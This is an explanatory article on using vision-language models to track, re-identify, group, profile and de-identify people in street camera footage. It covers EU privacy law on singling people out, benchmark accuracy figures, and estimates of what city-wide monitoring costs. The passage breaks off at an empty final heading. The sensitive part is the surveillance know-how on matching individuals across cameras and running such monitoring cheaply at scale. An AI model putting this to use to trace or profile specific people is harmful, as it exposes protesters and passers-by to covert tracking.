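# Vision-language models for de-identifying, matching and grouping people in street video

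## What does it mean to de-identify, match, group or profile people in video?

Since the 1990s, computer vision researchers have worked on programs that find people in camera footage and follow them from place to place. Vision-language models (VLMs), a recent addition, take images or video together with text and answer in text, so an operator can ask in ordinary English whether the woman in the red coat came back. Older systems needed a model trained for each job. The jobs differ enough that a system can do one well and another badly.

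In this example, a shopping street has two cameras. Camera A covers the square in front of the town hall. Camera B is round the corner, two hundred metres away, and their views do not overlap. Over ten minutes, twenty people pass through camera A's view: a family of four, a courier with a green delivery box, nine people holding a small protest, and six others. A little later, twenty people pass camera B. Ten of them were on the square earlier (the family, the courier and five protesters on their way home), and ten are new.

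### The tasks

Detection means finding the people in each frame and drawing a box round each one. Tracking joins the boxes from frame to frame, so the courier's half-minute ride across the square becomes one moving person rather than 750 separate boxes. It works within a single camera's view and relies on people moving very little in the twenty-fifth of a second between frames.

Re-identification is needed when a person can no longer be followed continuously. If the courier rides out of camera A's view and somebody with a green box appears at camera B four minutes later, the task is to decide whether they are the same person, which doesn't require a name. In *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*, a standard survey of the field, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020) allow the query to be a photograph, a stretch of video or a written description. They say the task is hard because cameras film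 people from different angles, in different light and at different resolutions, objects such as vans may block part of the view, and people change their clothes. Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) add in *Evolution of ReID* that different people can look remarkably alike, a problem that is especially severe for two couriers in the same company jacket.

Identification links a person in the footage to a name or to a record such as a police file or customer account. Face recognition is the best-known method. The American digital-rights group EFF describes it as comparing an unknown person's faceprint (a mathematical representation of the face) with those of known people, which may produce several candidates. A name badge or a van's number plate could also identify the courier, even when no face is visible.

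Social group detection means deciding which people are together. Distance alone can give the wrong answer, because two commuters at a crossing may stand closer to each other than a father does to his child who has run ahead. A protest is harder, because the protesters share a purpose but some of them may have met only ten minutes ago, and a bystander may have stopped among them to read a placard.

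Profiling means inferring traits from what is visible: the courier's occupation from the box, the family's income from their clothes, a protester's politics from a placard, a passer-by's religion from a headscarf. Recital 24 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) describes profiling as a way to make decisions about people, or to analyse or predict their preferences, behaviours and attitudes. These inferences vary in reliability, since the green box is decent evidence of a job but a worn coat is poor evidence of income.

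De-identification means altering the footage so that neither people nor software can recognise anyone in it or link one appearance of the same person to another. A city that wants to publish the video for traffic research might blur the faces or replace each person with a grey outline.

### Two opposite uses of "de-identify"

De-identification has a settled meaning in privacy law and data management. In *De-Identification of Personal Information*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Garfinkel (2015) describes it as removing identifying information from a dataset so that nobody can link the data with specific individuals. The review *Person de-Identification* extends this definition to images, video and gait, and requires that neither people nor AI tools can identify the person.

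People sometimes use "de-identify" loosely to mean its opposite. Somebody who asks a model to "de-identify" the man in the grey hoodie may want to know who he is. The established word for that is de-anonymisation. InterPARES Trust's *de-anonymization*, an entry in an archivists' terminology database, gives a 2012 British government definition of the term as determining the identity of the individual behind a pseudonymised dataset. AI research uses the same word, as in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which is about unmasking the owners of pseudonymous internet accounts. From here on, "de-identify" means only hiding people, and "identification" means attaching a name to them.

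"Re-identify" also has two meanings. In the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), it means undoing the de-identification of personal data, which is an offence if done knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that de-identified the data. Engineers use it to mean matching a person across cameras, whether or not anyone hid the person's identity first. A researcher who matches the courier between two raw recordings has re-identified the courier in the engineers' sense, but has not committed that offence. The engineers' sense applies below.

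Definitions of "de-identified" also differ in strictness. Garfinkel uses the term for data that someone might later trace back to individuals, and avoids "anonymization" because some data that people thought was anonymous turned out not to be. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, is stricter. In a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), it tells organisations not to call data "de-identified" if individuals are still identifiable. This limits when the term can be used for video, because a blurred face can look like protection without providing it. The courier, for example, might still be recognised by the green box.

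### What was possible before VLMs

Much of this work needs no language model. Bhuiyan and colleagues trace re-identification back to 1997, when Huang and Russell modelled how appearance changes between cameras whose views do not overlap. For years researchers designed the features by hand, using colour histograms, edges and textures, and later labels for clothing and gender. From 2014 they trained neural networks to compare appearances.

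The result was a chain of models, each trained for one task. A detector cuts the people out of every frame, and a tracker joins each person's cut-outs into a sequence. A third model turns each cut-out into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. If an embedding had only two numbers, the courier might be (0.9, 0.1) at camera A and (0.8, 0.2) at camera B, and the mother (0.2, 0.9) at camera B. The two courier pictures would be 0.14 apart, while the courier at camera A and the mother would be 1.06 apart. Real embeddings are longer. The system in *Following the Clues* (Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 numbers, and one of the hand-designed schemes uses more than 26,000.

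Developers train the network to produce these numbers by showing it many pictures of people with known identities. A penalty called the triplet loss pushes the network to place two pictures of one person closer together than pictures of two different people. To match a query picture q against a gallery of stored pictures g₁ to gₙ, the system looks for the gᵢ with the smallest distance d(f(q), f(gᵢ)), where f is the embedding model. Sorting the whole gallery by that distance gives a ranked list.

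Clustering uses the same distances without a query. The two cameras yield forty pictures, one per person per camera, and a perfect clustering would sort them into thirty piles, ten of them holding two pictures. An operator who had never heard of the courier would still get a pile showing that somebody with a green box was on the square and then, four minutes later, round the corner. (These are piles of pictures of one person. Finding the family takes social group detection.)

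A practical weakness of the older chain is the manual labour it requires. Ye and colleagues note that a model trained in one place often needs new labelled examples in the next, and someone has to label them by matching people across cameras by hand.

### What a VLM adds

A detector outputs boxes and an embedding model outputs numbers, and neither can describe what the courier is carrying unless a developer trained it to. A VLM joins an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, to a large language model, which processes those numbers alongside the words of the question. Molmo-7B, the VLM in Aufschläger and colleagues' experiments, was trained on material from many domains, so the operator can change the question without changing the model, though it usually costs more to run per frame.

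That flexibility makes the output less tidy. An embedding model gives a distance, and an engineer can decide how small it must be to count as a match. A VLM's output is a sentence, which may be a sensible abstention because the picture is too dark to tell, or a fluent but wrong answer.

Researchers often combine the two. Aufschläger and colleagues had Molmo write a structured description of each pedestrian's visible features and fed it into a re-identification system alongside an ordinary image embedding. They note that the same descriptions could help people who want to hide identities, by showing which clues besides the face need removing. Researchers also call CLIP a vision-language model, but it is an embedding model under the definition used here, because it places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space and writes no text.

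### How to count the mistakes

Precision and recall apply to any system that picks things out. Suppose camera A's footage shows 20 people, and the detector draws 18 boxes, 16 on people and two on shop-window mannequins. Precision is the share of the boxes that are right, 16 out of 18, or 89%. Recall is the share of the real people it found, 16 out of 20, or 80%. A more cautious detector would probably have higher precision and lower recall.

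The main measure of re-identification is usually Rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries whose top-ranked result is the right person. For example, camera A's pictures of the ten people who reappear could be the queries, and camera B's pictures the gallery. If the top result is right for seven of the ten people, Rank-1 accuracy is 70%. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) relies mainly on this measure because its subject is tracking, where only the first result counts.

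Mean average precision also covers the rest of the list. Suppose camera B stored three pictures of the courier, ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. The mother has two pictures, ranked 2nd and 4th, giving precisions of 1/2 and 2/4, which average 0.50. The mean over both queries is 0.61. An investigator who needs every sighting of the courier may care more about the last correct picture than the first. Ye and colleagues proposed the mean inverse negative penalty for this. For each query, it divides the number of correct pictures by the place of the lowest one, which gives 3/6 for the courier.

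These matching scores assume that the person is somewhere in the gallery. That is always true in Market-1501, a widely used benchmark filmed in daylight by six cameras outside a supermarket. Aufschläger and colleagues describe its test as 3,368 query pictures of 750 people, compared against a gallery of 19,732 pictures that includes at least one of each person. In street video, the person may not be in the gallery at all. Ten of the people on the square never reach camera B, but a ranking still produces a "best" match for each of them.

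In an open-set search, the person sought may not be in the gallery, so the system must be able to return no match. The survey *Person Re-identification* (2016) describes the usual method, which is to accept the top result only if its similarity passes a threshold. What the system does with an unmatched person depends on the use. In *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores* (2025), the system creates a new entry for them. *Deep Ranking for Person Re-identification via Joint Representation Learning* (2015) instead tests a watch-list, with a few known people and a large crowd who are not on it.

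The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. With one picture per person from each camera, there are 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons between the two cameras. Ten of these compare two pictures of the same person, and the other 390 compare different people. Four wrong matches among the 390 give a false match rate of about 1%.

Each search involves twenty comparisons. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the system has an 18% chance of matching an absent person to somebody (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 500 people in the gallery, the chance is above 99%. So it matters whether a published error rate is per comparison or per search. The false accept rate in *Person Re-identification* is per search, so if two of the ten absent people get a match, it is 20%. The survey pairs it with the detection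 and identification rate, the share of people present in the gallery whom the system accepts and identifies correctly. If one of the seven correct top results falls below the threshold, that rate is 60%. A stricter threshold tends to lower both rates, and in 2016 recognition was still poor at low false accept rates.

### Singling out without a name

A guard who tells a colleague to stop "the one with the green box" has singled out one person without using a name. European data protection law takes this into account. Under Recital 26 of the European Union's regulation, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". The test covers means that the organisation holding the data or anyone else might use, and it considers cost, time, available technology and technological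 developments. Footage is anonymous and outside the regulation only if the people in it are not identifiable under this test. The EU is reforming its digital law, but the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Under the EDPB's draft, identifying somebody means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. Its example is live CCTV of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The description "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" therefore identifies an individual. This is broader than attaching a name or record to somebody, and "singling out" is the better term for it.

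Matching a person across cameras makes them easier to single out because it adds attributes to their record. The EDPB notes that the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. Camera A alone shows a man in a dark jacket leaving a protest, and three men may fit that description. Linking him to footage from camera B adds that he then unlocked a blue bicycle outside a particular building. Over weeks, such links could resemble another of the EDPB's examples, in which phone location tracks without names reveal where each user lives and works.

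Whether footage is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The same footage can be anonymous for one holder and personal data for another, such as a neighbour who may recognise the courier by the bicycle. The chance of identification does not have to be zero, only insignificant in practice, and it depends partly on how much work identification takes. The EDPB expects AI, and AI agents in particular, to cut the time and cost further. A few years ago, someone had to watch a week of recordings, or train a model, to find the person with the black suit and the dog. A VLM can search for that person from the description alone, without being trained for the task.

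## How does a vision-language model work through hours of street video?

A street camera running at 25 frames a second records 2.16 million frames a day, far more than a VLM can take in at once. *How does Gemini process videos?*, a blog post quoting Google's documentation, puts the limit at slightly less than an hour of video for a Gemini model with room for a million tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and pictures). That limit applies after the software has discarded most of the frames. Engineers therefore build a chain of steps that narrows the footage before the VLM answers a question. Each step loses information that later steps can rarely recover.

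### From the camera to the answer

The first step is to sample frames from the video. Google's current documentation gives a default of one frame per second, which reduces the courier's half-minute ride across the square from 750 frames to 30. If the courier hands somebody a packet in 0.4 seconds, there is only a 40% chance that a sampled frame shows the exchange. At five metres a second, the courier also moves five metres between frames, too far for a tracker that relies on small movements. A system that needs unbroken tracks can run a specialist detector and tracker that need little compute on the full-rate video, and pass only a selection to the VLM.

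Small figures are a problem for the detector too. Suppose camera A's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 40 metres at the far side of the square. Each metre there spans 48 pixels, so an adult is about 84 pixels tall and a face about seven pixels wide. The detector may still find the person, but a name badge would be unreadable. Occlusion causes a different problem. If a van hides the courier for five seconds, the tracker may end one track and start another, and the records then show two couriers instead of one.

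Next, the system turns the pictures into embeddings, or into tokens for the VLM. According to the blog post, Gemini used 258 tokens per frame. If those tokens were spread evenly over a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture, each would cover a patch about 90 pixels square, enough to hold the distant adult and some pavement. Real encoders don't divide pictures this neatly, but the estimate helps explain why small figures are hard to recognize. Cropping the picture to one person and enlarging the crop gives the VLM more tokens for that person, but it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. It also removes the surroundings, so a crop of the child who ran ahead no longer shows the father.

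The system then stores the results in an index so that it doesn't have to process all the video again for every question. An index can hold embeddings, written descriptions or both. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of written descriptions for video from police body-worn cameras. A model processes the picture and sound of each 30-second window together, and its structured output goes into a searchable database. Officers ask questions in plain language through an agent, a program in which a language model can take several steps by itself. The agent searches the database, picks out candidate windows, and must run the model again to judge those windows before citing them.

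That second look removes false matches but does little about missed ones. If the stored description mentions a cyclist but not the green box, a search for the box may miss that window, so the judge never checks it. If searching the descriptions finds 80% of the courier's appearances and the judge accepts 90% of those, the officer gets 72% of all the appearances.

Long gaps between appearances are harder still. Someone who crosses the square at nine, noon and five gets three separate entries in the index, and only re-identification, which is error-prone, can join them. Google's newer Flash models have an "agentic" mode that moves along the timeline and loads only the parts it needs. Google describes this mode as up to 88% more token-efficient and about 7% better in quality on long videos. It would presumably work poorly for vague questions, because the model needs some clue about which minutes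 to load.

### VESSI, a worked example

In *VESSI* (October 2026), Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues describe a system that uses a VLM only to judge single frames. It looks for crimes rather than particular people, and it does no tracking. The software takes one frame per second and asks the model a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it shows a fight. It logs the answer with the time and the source video. Any reply other than a clear yes or no counts as "unclear" and raises no alert. The yes answers with the highest confidence go on a shortlist for an officer to check against the original footage. That confidence reflects the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, and Cavasin and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability of a crime.

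They tested it on 950 videos (about 34 hours in total) from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance footage sorted into 13 types of crime. Each question came in three wordings, from direct to roundabout. The four models are open, have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and date from 2025 or earlier.

UCF-Crime labels whole videos and not frames, so there was no answer key for most of the material. Cavasin and colleagues made up a score for this situation, the Composite Model Utility Score:

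CMUS = C + T − 0.5D − H

C is coverage, the share of videos in which at least one frame gets a yes. T is the time saved, and D is the share of frames that get a yes. H, the "hallucination index", penalises models that almost always answer yes. Each video scores from −0.5, if under 10% of its frames get a yes, up to 1.5, if at least 95% do, and H is the average score. The researchers also checked 5,909 frames from 65 videos by hand, and the last two columns below show the results.

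| Model | C | D | T | CMUS | Crime frames found | False alarms on other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 67% | 16% | 85% | 1.60 | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 74% | 27% | 65% | 1.19 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL (2024) | 96% | 62% | 74% | 0.68 | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP (2023) | 99% | 83% | 91% | 0.28 | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP found nearly all the crime frames, but only because it flagged nearly every frame. Qwen2.5-VL, the best-performing model, missed three quarters of the frames in which a person could recognise the crime. This matters less for a first sift, since an officer may need only one good frame per incident, but the model flagged no frames at all in a third of the crime videos. All four models had their lowest coverage on shootings. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 87% of fight videos but only 23% of shooting videos, perhaps because a gun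 is small and a shot is over quickly.

The hand-checked columns are a better guide than the CMUS. A model as fast as Qwen2.5-VL that answered no to every question would find nothing, yet it would score 0 + 0.85 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.35, ahead of LLaVA-1.5. Cavasin and colleagues note that the CMUS ranks the models in the same order as their false alarm rates, which is not very surprising for a score that penalizes yes answers so heavily.

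The 85% "time saved" compares computing time with playback time. Qwen2.5-VL took about 23 minutes to process 156 minutes of video. Nobody timed officers checking the alerts, so the figure doesn't measure how much police time was saved.

Wording mattered a good deal. With the middle wording, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames. Answering this way prevents false alarms, but here it also cut the share of crime frames the model found to 17%.

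On 50 videos with no crime, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly flagged 0.07% of frames as showing a crime. At one frame per second, a camera produces 86,400 frames a day, so the same rate would produce about 60 false alarms per camera per day for each type of crime. Across 10,000 cameras, that would be about 600,000 a day for each type. A strict shortlist would reduce false alarms but would also cause more missed crimes.

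### How far can the answers be trusted?

Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, instead had each VLM write a short description of a clip. A separate text model, without access to the video, then chose the label that best fitted the description. They tested small versions of NVILA (2024), Gemma 3 (2025), Qwen2.5-VL (2025) and VideoLLaMA 3 (2025).

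On clips that showed either a fight or normal activity, the models were right 82% to 86% of the time, with false alarm rates between 9% and 25%. With 14 labels to choose from (13 crimes and "normal"), accuracy was only 27% to 35%, even though a video counted as correct if any of its segments got the right label. Showing the models a few worked examples helped some and harmed others. NVILA's accuracy rose from 27% to 45%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 5% to 18%. Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 34% to 30%, and its false alarm rate rose from 22% to 69%. Benschop and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points mean little.

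Blurring faces lowered accuracy on the fight clips by 2 to 5 points, and replacing whole bodies with generated ones lowered it by 4 to 11. A camera system can therefore blur every face and still detect most fights.

Video from a body-worn camera is harder for a model to analyze than video from a camera on a pole, because the camera moves with the officer and visibility is often poor. The events that matter are also rare, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real police footage. Princeton Engineering's article *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (September 2026) reports that the dataset has 185 hours of public video from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, and that thirty-three students marked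 clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute for actions such as running, handcuffing someone or drawing a weapon.

The best of the 12 models got basic details right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips, and the worst 11%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had trouble telling when a weapon was out. Chung thinks 95% would still be too low for real use. The results are already dated, since the other models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, both from 2025. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments buy.

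Newer models are much better at simple visual questions, but they aren't consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models released since late July 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people, over half of them with pictures. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, they calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86% on that measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%.

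About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%), both of which matter in a crowded square. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failed cases. Longer reasoning helped little on visual questions. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency by only three points on these questions, compared with 42 points on mathematical ones. The models declined to give a definite answer in just 4% of the wrong responses.

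These percentages don't transfer directly to street video, because the questions are single-turn puzzles with still images, and the researchers kept only ones that some model had already got wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also found persistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

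A second model may be a weak check on the first, because models tend to fail on the same tasks and for the same reasons. In one group of spatial questions from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models, found that when five or more failed a task, typically 80% of those failed for the same reason.

### What it costs to watch a city

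In a March 2025 article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) put the price of analysing video with a Gemini model at roughly 10 cents per hour of video. At that price, a city with 10,000 cameras running all day would pay 10,000 × 24 × $0.10 = $24,000 a day, or $2.40 per camera.

The same sum at late-2026 prices depends on the model and on how many tokens a second of video uses. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, gives roughly 300 tokens a second at the default resolution and 100 at low resolution, but a ten-second clip in its test used only 660, or 66 a second. The table uses 66 and 300 as the ends of the range. The prices come from Google and from Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). The last two columns come from Kelly and colleagues, who did not include the oldest model in their main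 results.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | City per day, 66 tokens a second | City per day, 300 tokens a second | Right on a single try, all questions | Consistently right, visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $5,700 | $25,900 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $17,100 | $77,800 | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $42,800 | $194,400 | 87% | 42% |
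| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $228,100 | $1,036,800 | 94% | 67% |

At 300 tokens a second, the cheapest model costs almost exactly what Stanley estimated. The models a city could most easily afford to run on all its video are also the least reliable by a large margin.

These costs cover only the video input. Google also charges for the model's answers, including its reasoning tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged about 3,100 reasoning tokens per question in Kelly and colleagues' test. At $2.50 per million tokens, one such question per camera per minute would add about $111,000 a day.

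Google's lowest price per token has not fallen as fast as the cost of getting an AI answer of a given quality. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That rate would cut $24,000 to about $270 over the 21 months since Stanley's article. A city that sends in every second of video would not see that saving, because it pays for every token however good the model is. Morph even expects the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash to double in January 2027.

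A city can still get close to $270 by sending less video at a lower rate. Google halves its rates for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. If a cheap detector also passed on only the one second in ten in which something moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 66 tokens per second of video would cost about $285 a day. The city would then depend on the detector not to miss anything.

A city could also run an open model on its own computers, which Stanley expected to become more common. In the VESSI tests, Qwen2.5-VL took about 0.145 seconds per frame on a single consumer graphics card. At one frame a second and one question per frame, one card could keep up with nearly seven cameras, and ten thousand cameras would need about 1,450 cards. If each drew the roughly 215 watts that Cavasin and colleagues recorded, the cards would use about 7,500 kilowatt-hours a day, or about $1,100 of electricity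 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cards, other hardware and staff would cost extra, as would asking more questions about each frame.

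## Can these models recognise the same person across cameras?

A VLM can attempt re-identification directly by comparing the courier's picture from camera A with several pictures from camera B. The best models of 2025 did this well when they had four pictures to choose from. Searching a whole city's footage still depends on specialist models, though a VLM can now improve their results by rechecking the top few matches.

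### One right answer among four

*MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 VLMs, six commercial and nine open, on 4,142 questions across ten tasks, each with its own source dataset. Each question has a query and four gallery pictures, and the model must give the letter of the picture that shows the same person as the query. The other three pictures show people drawn at random from the same dataset. Guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for four of the models, and its last column covers all 15.

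| Task | Questions | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Grok-4 | Models under 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour pictures | 702 | 92.3% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 24.8% | 8 |
| Changed clothes | 500 | 78.6% | 67.4% | 63.0% | 29.0% | 5 |
| Partly hidden people | 200 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 17.5% | 3 |
| Drone pictures | 119 | 76.5% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 23.5% | 5 |
| Computer-generated people | 856 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 29.9% | 3 |
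| Groups | 162 | 96.3% | 97.5% | 93.2% | 21.0% | 6 |
| Sketch to photograph | 200 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 66.5% | 1 |
| Written description to photograph | 500 | 82.2% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 2 |
| Infrared to colour | 491 | 63.1% | 52.5% | 55.4% | 34.6% | 5 |
| Thermal to colour | 412 | 59.7% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 29.1% | 7 |

GPT-4.1 had the best score on seven of the ten tasks. It was right 92.3% of the time on ordinary pictures, 78.6% after a change of clothes and 59.7% when the query came from a thermal camera. Infrared matters more than thermal imaging in practice because surveillance cameras commonly use it at night, and GPT-4.1 chose the wrong person in more than a third of the infrared questions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher. Some tasks leave little room for improvement, though. For example, GPT-4.1 missed only one of the 200 questions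 about partly hidden people.

Li and colleagues examined 162 of GPT-4.1's mistakes on thermal images. The model usually described the person in the query correctly but then gave too much weight to small details. When several candidates wore puffer jackets, it compared the jackets closely and neglected how the people were walking.

Eight of the 15 models scored under 30% on ordinary pictures, but this doesn't prove that they can't tell people apart. InternVL2.5-38B scored 28% on ordinary pictures but 65% after a change of clothes, which should be harder. Grok-4 scored 25% when the query was an ordinary photograph and 75% when it was a written description. InternVL2.5-78B scored 18.6% on the 500 clothing-change questions, so low that guessing would produce it less than once in a thousand tries. Some models refused to answer or returned nothing, and others may have had trouble handling five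 pictures at once, so the low scores reflect several kinds of failure.

In the group task, the model sees a group of people at one camera and has to find the same group at another. GPT-4.1 got 96.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 97.5%, a difference of two questions. Both did better than on single people. A likely reason is that a family of four offers four sets of clothes to compare, and two families rarely match on all of them. The instructions also told the models what to look for, such as the positions of the people relative to each other. Somebody had already marked out each group, so these scores don't show that a model can tell a family from four strangers at a crossing. They do suggest that a person is easier to follow when with others. For example, a father in a dark jacket may be easier to recognise when he is beside a child in a yellow coat.

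Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL models on video, asking them to match clips to written descriptions of people. The seven-billion-parameter version found 87% of the true matches, and 76% of the matches it declared were right. The 72-billion-parameter version did no better overall (80% and 79%). One of the three video sources was a collection of gym workouts. GPT-4.1 had written the descriptions from the clips themselves, so they contained much more detail than a witness who glimpsed the courier for five seconds would remember.

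### From four pictures to a city

GPT-4.1 chose the right picture over three wrong ones 92.3% of the time. Suppose that its errors on each wrong picture were independent, and that it had the same chance p of preferring the right picture to any one of them. Then p³ = 0.923, which makes p about 0.974, and its accuracy against n wrong pictures would be pⁿ. With camera B's twenty pictures, 19 of them wrong, accuracy would fall to about 60%. Against 100 wrong pictures, it would be about 7%. After a change of clothes, the same calculation gives 22% at camera B and almost zero against 100 wrong pictures.

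It is unrealistic to assume that errors are independent, because they are concentrated among people who look alike. A man in a yellow raincoat is easy to pick out of a crowd, but the model may mistake a courier in a company jacket for a colleague. Suppose the model never confuses 80% of people with anyone else and makes all its mistakes on the other 20%. To score 92.3% overall with four pictures to choose from, it must be right on 61.5% of the second group. Against 100 wrong pictures, it would fail on nearly all of that group but still find everyone else, for an accuracy of about 80%. A test with four pictures can't distinguish this model from one with independent errors, which would score 7% against 100 wrong pictures.

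The 7% is also the worst case if the wrong pictures show random strangers and the model compares pictures as reliably in a long list as in a short one. Under those conditions, if p differs from person to person, average accuracy can only be higher than the simple calculation gives, because distinctive people stay easy to find however long the list is.

Police looking for a man in a black jacket outside a football ground will probably have to search images of many people in black jackets. *NearID* (2026) tests how well models distinguish different things that look nearly alike against the same background. The open model Qwen3-VL 30B scored 49.7%, against 99.2% for an embedding model trained on such near misses. VLMs tend to mistake different things for the same one when the background matches, even when instructed to ignore it. The test covers objects in general, not people specifically, but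 the problem may also affect street video because a fixed camera films everyone against the same background.

Li and colleagues tested galleries of five to ten pictures, with 100 queries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 30% lower with nine pictures than with five. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed high and varied by a few points, about what chance would produce with so few queries. Li and colleagues call GPT-4o promising for large galleries, but they tested at most ten pictures, half of what camera B collected in ten minutes.

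Specialist models have been tested on far larger galleries. In *FlexiReID*, Sun, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one that accepts a written description, a sketch or an infrared picture as the query, and used it to search whole test galleries. MMReID-Bench takes some of its questions from two of the same datasets, which allows a rough comparison. With written descriptions, GPT-4.1 found the right person among four pictures 82.2% of the time, and the specialist found the right person in the whole gallery 55.8% of the time. With infrared queries, the specialist scored higher even though it searched the whole gallery, at 67.9% compared with 63.1% for GPT-4.1 among four pictures.

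The specialist owes this to its training. On another dataset, it put the right person first for 69.2% of written descriptions, while CLIP, the embedding model it started from, managed 12.6%. (Its 84.9% for sketches on the same dataset is less impressive than it sounds, because software had drawn the sketches from photographs.)

Specialist models have an even larger lead in daylight, when people's clothes are unchanged. In Aufschläger and colleagues' experiments, ResNet50, a network design from 2016, scored 94.3% on Market-1501, which has a gallery of 19,732 pictures. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower when it had to distinguish the person from only three strangers.

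A VLM can't take in all 19,732 pictures in the Market-1501 gallery at once, and comparing each one with the query in turn is slow. In *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, Li and Gong (2026) timed a small VLM at 67.8 milliseconds per pair on one graphics card. At that speed, one search of the gallery would take 22 minutes. A specialist model computes each picture's embedding once, stores it, and can then compare it with any new query almost instantly.

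### Adding words to the embedding

Researchers have therefore tried to give the specialist model some of the VLM's knowledge. *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (2026) describes two common methods: having a language model write captions as training data, and adding text features to image features. Researchers hope that words preserve details that an embedding blurs. *Beyond Pedestrians* (2026), which uses captions for matching in video, points out that averaging a person's appearance over many pictures may lose the hairstyle or the colour of the shoes.

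Aufschläger and colleagues' system, cRID, adds Molmo's descriptions to an image embedding. It is a useful test of that hope because they also measured each part alone. Each description is a small graph, with nodes such as "backpack" and attributes such as "black", and a network turns the graph into a second embedding. The image model in the main version is Meta's DINOv2. The table gives Rank-1 accuracy. The CUHK03 images come from two cameras on a Hong Kong university campus. The last two columns give results for systems trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

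| System | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | Market-1501 to CUHK03 | CUHK03 to Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.3% | 61.6% | 9.9% | 54.8% |
| DINOv2 | 93.0% | 67.1% | 7.1% | 57.5% |
| Text graph alone | 31.8% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 25.9% |
| DINOv2 with text graph | 82.7% | 56.9% | 10.7% | 25.8% |
| ResNet50 with text graph | 47.5% | 19.9% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

Aufschläger and colleagues stress the transfer from Market-1501 to CUHK03, where adding the graph raised DINOv2's accuracy from 7.1% to 10.7%, or about 50 more people found in 1,400 queries. They consider this setting the most realistic because it goes from clean pictures to messy ones. But plain ResNet50 reached 9.9% without any text, and adding the graph lowered its accuracy. In the other three settings, the graph lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 10 to 32 points.

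The graph alone did best in that one transfer, at 12.4%. Descriptions like "black backpack" may transfer between cameras better than the features these image models had learned. The evidence is weak, though, because every system in that column failed on at least seven people in eight. Li and Gong's specialist model, which was also trained on Market-1501 and uses no text, reached 37.1% on CUHK03.

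### A second look at the shortlist

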